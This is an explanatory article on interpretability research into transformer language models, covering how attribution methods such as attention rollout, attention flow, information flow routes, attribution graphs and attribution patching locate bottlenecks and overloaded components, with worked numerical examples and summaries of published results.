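# Finding bottlenecks and overloaded parts inside transformer models with attribution methods

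## What are a bottleneck and an overloaded part in a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It predicts the next piece of a text by passing numbers through a stack of layers, each containing many parts that researchers can measure separately. Attribution methods score how much each part contributed to a particular output. Researchers use these scores to find the parts a behaviour depends on. When a model fails, they also use them to investigate whether information had to pass through too narrow a place, or whether one part had too much to carry. Researchers have not agreed on a single method or set of definitions, and much of the newest work consists of preprints on small models with public weights.

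### The parts

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table supplies a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each token, with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. From there on the model keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Every layer holds several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP block. Each of these components takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

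$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of its MLP block. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component uses it. For a fixed input, this roughly multiplies the vector by a constant, so the result is still a sum of the same terms, each rescaled. The constant can change, however, when a researcher changes something earlier in the model.

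Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head computes a short value vector from the residual stream, often only 64 or 128 numbers long. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions, converts the result back to the width of the stream and adds it at the current position. A separate calculation sets the weights by comparing a query vector at the receiving position with a key vector at each possible source, so where a head takes information from is determined separately from what it takes. In "The capital of France is", a head might carry information about "France" to the position of "is", where the model has to predict the next word.

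An MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, typically to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and compresses the result back to the width of the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, heads usually route information, while MLP blocks transform it and retrieve facts, though they qualify both claims with "primarily" and "often".

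After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls a component's term its direct logit attribution.

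Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the prediction was from the actual next token. The lower the probability the model gave that token, the higher the loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight in the model's matrices, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each training step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

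### Attribution and concentration

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input or component contributed to a chosen output. A head with a large attribution for "Paris" may have none for a comma. Logits have no absolute scale, since adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Researchers therefore often attribute the difference between two logits, such as "Paris" minus "Rome".

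Concentration is the degree to which a few components or positions account for most of the attribution. Suppose components A, B and C add 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, and nothing else contributes. A accounts for 75% of the total of 4.0. Now suppose a researcher removes A, and component D, which had contributed nothing, adds 2.5.

| Component | Intact model | Without A |
|---|---|---|
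| A | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The logit falls by 0.5, an eighth of its total, although A had supplied three quarters of that total. A was therefore not a bottleneck, even though the flow was concentrated in it.

Two measurements of A differ here. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) names them with terms from causal inference. A's direct effect, 3.0, counts only what passes straight from A to the logit. Its total effect, 0.5, is the change in the logit when a researcher replaces A's output and lets every later component recompute. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a component also deprives later components of their input.

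### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a part through which information needed for a behaviour must pass, so that limiting the part limits the behaviour. Whether a part is a bottleneck therefore depends on the behaviour. In the earlier example, suppose the right answer has a single rival, whose logit is 0. When A is limited and D compensates, the probability of the right answer falls from 98.2% to 97.1%. If D did not compensate, the right answer's logit would fall to 1.0 and its probability to 73.1%, but it would still beat its rival. A would then be a bottleneck for the model's confidence but not for its choice of answer.

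A part can also be a bottleneck when it has hardly any direct attribution. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small two-layer models that had attention heads and no MLP blocks. An induction head continues repetitions. If "Anna Kovacs" occurs early in a text and "Anna" comes up again, the head raises the logit of "Kovacs". It finds the right place in the earlier text using a head one layer below, which gives each position information about the token just before it. This previous-token head need not add anything to the logit of "Kovacs" itself, so its direct logit attribution could be near zero while the induction head's is high. Removing it still breaks the repetition if the induction head has no other way to find its place. A later correction to the paper slightly qualifies this account, because two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

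Such detours are a normal result of the transformer's design. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that component outputs add up in the residual stream, so each component can influence any later one, however many layers lie between them. Information can therefore reach the output by many routes, and a high score on one route doesn't show whether the others would have been enough.

Elhage and colleagues use the word differently. Their "bottleneck activation" is a vector with fewer dimensions than the two activations it connects. The residual stream is one because information can only get from the neurons of one MLP block to those of another through it, and each block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons before that point as the stream has dimensions, and the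 same number after it. An attention head's value vector has even fewer dimensions than the stream. Bottlenecks of this kind are part of the architecture, so they are present in every model of the type and on every input, including those the model answers correctly. They can show where crowding is possible, but cannot explain why one answer failed and another did not.

In other work, researchers insert the bottleneck themselves. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) describes how to mix noise into a trained network's activations to measure, in bits, how much information the network needs for its answer. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the idea to transformers, and *IBCircuit* (2026) applies it to individual model components, including heads and MLP blocks. Because the inserted bottleneck is a measuring tool, its use doesn't show that the model had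 a narrow point before the noise was mixed in.

### Overload

A part is overloaded when it carries more information than it can keep separate, so its outputs interfere with each other. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) gives the closest theoretical account, which borrows from the study of graph neural networks, models that pass messages along the edges of a graph. Over-squashing occurs in these networks when too much information has to fit into a fixed-size vector and some of it gets distorted or lost. If every node has four neighbours, a node's vector has to absorb information from about four sources after one layer and about 1,000 after five. Lee illustrates the problem with a barbell-shaped graph, in which two dense clusters are joined by a few edges and everything one cluster sends to the other has to cross those few edges.

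The account comes with a measure. If $x_s$ is the input at position $s$ and $h_i$ the vector at position $i$ some layers later, the size of

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_s}$$

says how strongly $h_i$ responds to a small change in $x_s$. A value near zero means that the input at $s$ has all but vanished from the vector at $i$, which is how over-squashing would look. It is also how a model would look that had rightly ignored an irrelevant word, so low sensitivity points to overload only where the task needed the lost input.

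Heavy sharing alone does not amount to overload either. A vector space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and signals along these directions hardly disturb each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, note that the cosine similarity of two random vectors in $d$ dimensions has variance $1/d$, so the typical overlap in a stream of 4,096 dimensions is about 1/64. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares the stream to a radio band with millions of channels almost free of interference. This suggests that the alarming ratios of neurons to dimensions overstate the crowding. However, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by writing the negative of what is already there, which would make sense if room were scarce.

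Single neurons can also be overloaded. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to both legal terms and bird names does little harm in a text that contains only one of the two. It becomes overloaded when both appear and later components can no longer distinguish which one raised its activity.

Overload, concentration and bottlenecks can each occur without the others. A head that is the only route for a single fact is a bottleneck but isn't overloaded. If ten heads each supply a tenth of an answer, the work isn't concentrated, but all ten may still be overloaded and distort the information they carry. An overloaded head may also do no damage to an answer that reaches the output by another route. Parts that are both bottlenecks and overloaded matter most for explaining failures, and showing that a part is both requires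 evidence of each.

### Three meanings of "corrective signal"

In training, the corrective signal is the error signal: the gradient of the loss, passed backward from the output so that each weight can change. *Backward Lens* (2024) sets out the steps. The model runs forward and produces a prediction, a formula compares the prediction with the target to give the loss, and a backward pass then works through the layers in reverse order. For a layer that computes $z = xW$, the gradient of the weight matrix is

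$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^\top \delta$$

where $x$ is the layer's input from the forward pass and $\delta$ is the error factor that the later layers pass back. A weight gets a large update only if its input was active and a sizeable error reached its output. No such signal runs when somebody merely puts a question to a finished model. Researchers do compute gradients on finished models for attribution, but they usually take the gradient of a logit, and they leave the weights alone.

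Self-repair is different, and it happens within a forward pass. Later components make up for one that a researcher has removed, as D does in the table. No component has to detect the damage for this to happen. Two recent preprints disagree about the mechanism. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups that become active after the removal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the removed one in the intact model, and that the removal only ends this opposition. A rise of 2.5 in D fits either explanation, because D may have gone from 0 to 2.5 or from −2.5 to 0.

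Patrawala and colleagues use "correct" for a related effect that occurs without any damage to the model. In five of the seven families of open models they examined, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between the two contributions. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. In the OLMo models, whose training checkpoints are public, it emerged during pretraining. This effect complicates attribution because a contribution that looks large when it enters the residual stream may be partly cancelled one layer later. Despite the word "correct", the cancelled part is not necessarily something a reader of the output would recognise as a mistake.

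Finally, an error-detection signal is activity inside a model that indicates an error in the text, such as a pattern of activations that differs between "7 × 8 = 54" and "7 × 8 = 56". A model could have such a pattern and still build on the wrong product. Researchers usually look for these patterns with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues warn that an accurate probe shows only that the activations correlate with the label, not that the model uses the information in its own predictions.

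## How is influence traced from the input words to the answer?

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of a route, so it misses indirect influence, such as that of the previous-token head in the "Anna Kovacs" example. A method has to follow that influence back through every layer to connect the answer to the input words.

The last layer's attention weights are not a reliable guide to which input words influenced the answer. By that layer, the vector at each position mixes information from many tokens, so attention to the fifth position no longer means attention to the fifth word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed the problem in a six-layer model they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured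 how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the first layer, the attention weights ranked the words much as this test did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation was between −0.11 and 0.20 in the next four layers and 0.29 in the last.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to carry attention weights back to the input. Both start from a matrix $W$ for each layer, averaged over the heads, in which each row shows how one position divides its attention. A position also keeps its own running vector, so they average $W$ with the identity matrix $I$:

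$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Take two tokens and two layers with the same weights. Token 1 can attend only to itself, while token 2 attends 0.8 to token 1 and 0.2 to itself:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attention rollout reads each entry of $A$ as the share of a vector that comes from a position in the layer below. It multiplies the shares along each route and adds up the routes, which is the same as multiplying the matrices:

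$$A\,A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.64 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Information from token 1 can reach the final vector at position 2 by two routes. It can move to position 2 in the second layer, which contributes 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, or in the first, which contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Information from token 2 has only one route, staying at position 2 through both layers, which contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

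Attention flow treats the same entries as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow between the final vector and one input token. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. Token 1 has two routes, each limited to 0.4, and they share no pipes, so its maximum flow is 0.8. Token 2's single route can carry 0.6. Each token's flow is calculated separately with the whole network available, so the two values add up to 1.4 and are not shares of the answer.

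A narrow cut in the attention flow graph need not be a bottleneck in the model. In a flow network, the maximum flow always equals the minimum cut, which is the smallest total capacity that one would have to remove to separate the two ends. For token 1, that means cutting the two pipes of 0.4. But this theorem applies to flow that behaves like water in pipes, where whatever goes down one branch is missing from another. An attention head copies information, so it can send the same information to twenty positions without using any of it up.

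Abnar and Zuidema's results were mixed. In the last layer of their verb model, the correlation with the word-replacement test rose from 0.29 for raw attention to 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also compared the scores with input gradients on a sentiment task in DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, where the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) changes the capacities by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, setting negative products to zero and averaging over heads. This ties the scores to a particular output, whereas rollout gives the same scores whether one asks about "Paris" or "Rome". The method also computes one flow for all input tokens together, and this problem may have more than one best solution. In the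 two-token example, position 2 can send out 1.0 in total, of which 0.4 has to end at token 1. The other 0.6 can divide in many ways, so token 1 could score anything from 0.4 to 0.8 with the total unchanged. To leave exactly one best solution, the method adds a penalty that grows steeply as any pipe comes close to empty or full.

The resulting scores are provably Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint payoff fairly. But the payoff in the proof is the sum of the tokens' own flows, so the guarantee applies only to the graph, not to how much a word mattered to the model's answer.

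The method was tested by masking the highest-scoring words and measuring the average drop in the probability of the predicted label. On IMDB film reviews, the drop was 0.313 with plain attention weights as capacities, 0.491 with gradients and 0.498 with the product of the two. The best of eleven earlier methods reached 0.371, so most of the improvement seems to come from the gradients. On news articles, the new method only narrowly beat the best earlier one, 0.398 to 0.393, and on Yelp reviews an earlier method did better. All the models tested were classifiers in which every position can attend to every other, unlike models that generate text.

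Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in text-generating models, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested this in the preprint *RIFT* on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They replaced single words in the prompt and measured how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. In 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tested words exactly from earliest to latest, regardless of the text. In one of these models, the minimum cut was the entrance to the answer position in the last layer. The capacity of that cut grows with every position between the word and the answer, so an earlier word gets at least as much flow as a later one.

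Rollout has a similar effect because early tokens have many more routes to the answer. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Most of these routes are very weak, but rollout adds them all up.

Jin and colleagues score a word by its best single route instead. They treat each entry of $A$ as the conductance of a wire, add up the resistances (one divided by the entry) along a route, and take the inverse of the lowest total. In the two-token example, token 1's best route has a resistance of 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, and token 2's has 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.33. The order of the two tokens is now reversed, if only just:

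| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Attention flow | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Best single route | 0.29 | 0.30 |

On 576 new prompts, the best-route score had average correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of replacing words, depending on the dataset. Rollout, flow and distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37 on any dataset. The replacement test is noisy, since the effects of two random replacements for the same word correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. A simpler score, which rates a route only by its narrowest link, reached 0.48 to 0.63. This is better evidence for looking at narrow places than any result from maximum flow, but it comes from prompts of at most 307 tokens, most of them artificial, with one-token answers. Jin and colleagues offer only a hypothesis for why it works, which is that content travels by a few strong routes. In 94% to 100%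 of prompts, depending on the dataset, the best route from the word that held the answer made a single jump to the answer position.

All of these scores except the gradient-weighted flow use only attention weights, which show how strongly a head attends to each position but not how much information it takes from there. A head can attend strongly to a position and take almost nothing from it if the value vector there is close to zero. The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes the reverse case in a toy model that had to look up one bit in a memory. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, yet for most addresses the final position hardly concentrated its attention on the cell that held it. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers moved the attention to entirely different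 words with virtually no change in the prediction.

The identity matrix in $A$ stands for the connections that carry a position's own vector past each block, so Mondal and Jagtap are not quite fair when they also fault rollout for ignoring these connections. The weakness is that rollout always gives them a share of one half, even where a head's output is tiny next to the running vector. $A$ leaves out MLP blocks entirely.

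### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, work with the vectors that add up in the residual stream. They split each head's output further, into one vector per source position, equal to the attention weight times the transformed value. Then they score each vector $z_j$ in such a sum $y$ by how close it lies to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\left(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\right)$$

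The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each vector's importance is its proximity divided by the sum of all proximities. For example, the vectors (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) add up to (2, 1), which has size 3. The first vector's distance from this total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its proximity is 3 − 1 = 2. The second vector's distance is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so its proximity is 3 − 2 = 1. Their importances are therefore 2/3 and 1/3.

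The method builds the graph backward, starting at the final vector, from which the model predicts the next token. It computes the importance of each direct connection into that vector and keeps only those above a threshold. It then repeats this step for the vector at the other end of each remaining connection until it reaches the input. This takes one ordinary run of the model plus some arithmetic. On a batch of 50 prompts, Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds, while an automated search based on activation patching, which swaps in activations from a contrasting prompt, took 8 minutes.

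Ferrando and Voita compared flow routes with patching on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had used patching to identify the attention heads that do this. The flow routes consisted largely of the same heads, plus several that appeared whatever the sentence. These extra heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for a sentence with three different names. The routes therefore contain everything that helped build the final vector, including parts that do the same job for nearly any text.

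In a second task, the model had to complete a date range, such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17", with a later year. The heads for comparing numbers looked more important in the original sentence than in the contrasting one when the contrast's first year ended in 00, but not when it ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita see this as a sign that patching is fragile. Another possible reading is that the two contrasts test different things, because a model still has to compare numbers to continue after 01.

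The threshold can make the pruned graph look more concentrated than the flow it came from. At 0.03, ten heads that each supply 2% of a vector all disappear from the graph, though together they supply a fifth of the vector. Any measure then applied to the graph, such as PageRank, will be distorted too. Ferrando and Voita point out that MLP blocks also tend to score higher than heads simply because their method divides the attention block into many small pieces and leaves the MLP block whole.

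A more serious gap is that the scores have no sign. They measure how much of a vector came from a part, but not whether that part helped the answer. A head that writes a large vector in favour of "John" gets a high score even when the model outputs "Mary". A part that mainly erases what other parts wrote can get a score of zero. In (3, 1) + (−1, 0) = (2, 1), the second vector reduces the first entry from 3 to 2, but its importance is zero because its distance from the total, 4, is greater than the total's size, 3. Such erasures are probably common, given the cancellation between layers that Patrawala and colleagues found.

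### Attribution graphs

Influence is hard to trace through MLP blocks because their neurons are nonlinear and often polysemantic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studies an 18-layer language model by building a replacement model, in which a trained transcoder substitutes for the MLP blocks. The transcoder produces nearly the same output as the blocks from a small number of active features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the residual stream activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. Ideally, a feature represents one recognisable thing, such as the name of an aunt or uncle.

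The rest of the procedure applies to a single prompt. A transcoder never copies the MLP block exactly, so researchers record the difference on this prompt and add it back as a fixed error term. If the block outputs 3.0 where the transcoder gives 2.7, the error term is 0.3. The model with transcoders then gives the same output as the original, but only on this prompt.

Next they freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation, treating them as constants. With these fixed, everything that happens between two features is linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the technique to Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, breaks down the weight of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ into simple factors:

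$$w_{s \to t} = a_s \; e_t^\top J \, d_s$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, $d_s$ its decoder vector, $e_t$ the encoder vector of the target, and $J$ the matrix that describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source to the target. Suppose a feature at position 1 has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (1, 0). A head at position 2 attends to it with a weight of 0.8 and passes the vector on unchanged, so (1.6, 0) arrives. If the target's encoder vector is (0.5, 1), the connection has a weight of 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the encoder vector were (−0.5, 1), the weight would be −0.8. Unlike flow routes, the graph uses negative weights to show when one feature suppresses another.

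The finished graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. To make it readable, researchers prune weak connections and usually group related features by hand. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and the descriptions, and uses the model's own MLP neurons as nodes, so it doesn't require training a transcoder. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the approach to an image generator, where each graph explains one feature at one position and generation step.

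The graph has two gaps. Error terms have weight in it, but nobody knows what they represent, so a path that reaches one stops there. The second gap comes from freezing attention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the direct effects are then exact but leave out any influence a feature has on the attention patterns. Suppose that, in the example above, a feature at position 2 had raised the attention weight from 0.1 to 0.8. That feature would be responsible for most of the result, but the graph would have no edge for its effect on attention.

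### Why a head looked where it did

Anthropic's researchers found that for many prompts, attribution graphs leave out the important part of the computation, the step that determines which words the model attends to. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text about "Aunt Sally" that breaks off after a second "Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which showed that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

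Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by taking apart the attention score, the product of a query and a key from which the softmax computes the attention weights. If one writes the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

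Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature on the query side, $b_j$ and $u_j$ are the activation and direction of a feature on the key side, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. A large term means that this pair of features drew the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributed to every edge in the graph. This would be unmanageable for features many layers apart, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore place features in the residual stream after every layer, so each edge spans at most one layer of attention. This design loses the exact linearity that transcoders provide for the MLP blocks.

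In the "Aunt Sally" case, the heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' key-side input, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough, a difference they attributed to self-repair by later heads.

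The older graphs merged all the attention heads into one edge, which could hide why the model gave different answers. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red, but in both graphs the decisive input came from rather generic features at the word "banana". The difference lay in which heads carried the information. Some heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

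The interventions make these accounts more convincing than the decompositions alone, but they cover a handful of prompts on a model whose weights are not public. Another limitation is that Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores, not the final attention weights. A head may attend to a position because other positions scored low, and finding out why they did still requires manual inspection. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they could trace the choice of B to a "correct answer" feature at 1945, but error terms obscured how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

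Another approach is to train the model further so that it has fewer attention connections to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a method that removes most of them. Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. These figures apply to the retrained model, and the original may still use many connections for the same computation.

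*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026, preprint) traces how attention heads choose positions, without extra training, gradients or interventions. The method starts with each component's signed contribution to the logit, measured against the average over the vocabulary. It first divides a head's credit among the source positions, according to what each contributed to the head's output. It then divides the credit among the earlier components that shaped the head's queries, keys and values, whereas flow routes follow only the values. This repeats until all the credit has reached the input tokens.

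On 100 sentences of the "Mary and John" type, the method ranked "Mary" first among all positions in GPT-2 Small 97% of the time. An otherwise identical version that traced only the keys did so 21% of the time. The method also distinguished between two mentions of the same name. The second "John", which triggers the heads that suppress "John" as an answer, got 7.3% of the credit for "John", compared with 22.2% for the first. In control sentences without a repeated name, a name in the second position got 23.9% of the credit for itself and 8.7% of the credit for an unrelated name, so the suppression had cancelled nearly all the support that a name normally gives itself as an answer. The gap between the two mentions appeared in all five Pythia models that Chen and colleagues tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, though it was much smaller at 2.8 billion than in the next sizes up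 and down.

All of these tests used the same kind of sentence, for which the responsible heads in GPT-2 Small were already known. Chen and colleagues chose to split credit equally among queries, keys and values, rather than measuring each one's share in the model. They also found that MLP blocks and early heads accumulate credit simply because many routes pass through them, and that the known heads stood out only when queries, keys or values were examined separately. It would therefore be unclear where to look when studying a behaviour that nobody has mapped yet. They recommend the method as a complement to interventions, because a breakdown of one run cannot show what the model would have done without a given part.

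## How is the effect of one head or MLP block measured?

To find out what a model would have done without a given part, researchers have to change that part and run the model again. They usually do this with activation patching, which needs two prompts that differ in one respect. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use the clean prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should continue with "Spain", and the corrupted prompt "City: Beijing, Country:".

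The procedure takes three runs. The first processes the corrupted prompt and stores every component's activation. The second processes the clean prompt and records a score, such as the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China". The third repeats the clean prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its stored value and lets all later components recompute. The change in the score is the component's effect:

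$$I(n) = M(\text{clean prompt, with } a_n \text{ replaced by } a'_n) - M(\text{clean prompt})$$

Here $M$ is the score, $a_n$ is the activation of component $n$ on the clean prompt, and $a'_n$ is its activation on the corrupted prompt. If the score is 6 in the second run and 2 in the third, the total (not direct) effect is −4.

The result depends on the choice of prompts. The answer to both example prompts is a country, so a head that detects only this has the same activation in both. Patching it changes nothing and gives a score of zero, even though the model could not answer without that head. The result also depends on the direction of patching. Researchers can instead copy clean activations into the corrupted run and check whether the model answers "Spain" again. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Spain", corrupting one changes little, but restoring one brings the answer back.

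Activation patching has one advantage over setting a component's output to zero, because the replacement is a value that the component actually produces on some text. However, it requires a separate run for each component and prompt. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so 156 patched runs cover them all on one prompt. But Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model.

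### Estimating all the effects at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed before he co-wrote the paper with Kramár, replaces the patched runs with an estimate. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation:

$$\hat{I}(n) = (a'_n - a_n)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_n}$$

Suppose a head's output is (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (0, 4) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (3, −0.5). The output changes by (−1, 2), and the dot product of this change with the gradient gives an estimated effect of −3 − 1 = −4. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so estimating all their effects takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

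The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the old activation to the new one. This assumption fails badly when a function is saturated, meaning nearly flat. For example, the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, has a value of 0.993 and a slope of 0.0066 at an input of 5. If a patch moves the input from 5 to 0, the estimated change is −5 × 0.0066 ≈ −0.03. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the true change is 0.5 − 0.993 ≈ −0.49.

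The reverse patch overestimates the effect instead. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the estimate for a move from 0 to 5 is 1.25, more than twice the true value of 0.49. A component can therefore look negligible or very important depending on which prompt the researcher uses as the starting point.

Attention heads contain this function, because the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of the product between a key and the query when only that key changes. A head that puts 99.3% of its attention on "Barcelona" is in the flat region of the sigmoid, so its gradient is small and greatly underestimates the effect of swapping in a different key that would halve this attention.

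### Two kinds of missed component

Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with false negatives, components that matter but get a low estimate. False positives are easier to deal with, because a researcher can patch the components with the highest estimates and quickly find any that don't matter. This check misses false negatives because components with low estimates don't get patched.

Saturated attention is one source of false negatives. The repair recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and uses gradients only for the computation after that. In the sigmoid example, suppose the score rises by 4 for each unit of attention weight. Ordinary attribution patching gives −0.03 × 4 = −0.13, while the repaired version gives −0.49 × 4 = −1.97 (both products use unrounded values). The repaired result is exact if the rest of the network is linear. Recomputing all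 the weights takes less compute than two forward passes.

Other false negatives occur when effects cancel. Say a component adds 2.0 to the score directly but also causes a later layer to subtract 1.8, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the subtraction by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the real effect.

GradDrop addresses this problem by computing the estimate repeatedly, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. It then averages the absolute values, excluding the component's own layer. If the model in the example has 24 layers, the estimate is 2.0 when GradDrop blocks the layer that subtracts, and 0.02 for each of the 22 others. The average is 0.11, which is still too low but five times the original figure. GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer.

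AtP\* combines both repairs. On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, the attention repair accounted for most of the improvement among queries, keys and other parts of attention heads. GradDrop raised the estimates for a few badly underrated neurons. Two of the three most prominent ones had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which Kramár and colleagues offer as evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between two indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

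Even plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the alternatives the paper tested, such as patching components in blocks or in random subsets. The paper still uses random subsets for a final check, which puts a statistical upper limit on the size of any effect the ranking could have missed. The tests covered Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters but used few prompts, often a single pair.

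### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes a model's output backward through the layers and divides it among the inputs, using rules that aim to keep the total constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes the change as an ordinary forward pass with a modified backward pass, so the method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

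The rules treat certain quantities as constants, including the divisor in layer normalisation and a factor in GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's neurons. GELU multiplies its input $x$ by this factor, $\Phi(x)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The gradient accounts for how $\Phi(x)$ changes with $x$, while RelP uses $\Phi(x)$ itself as the slope.

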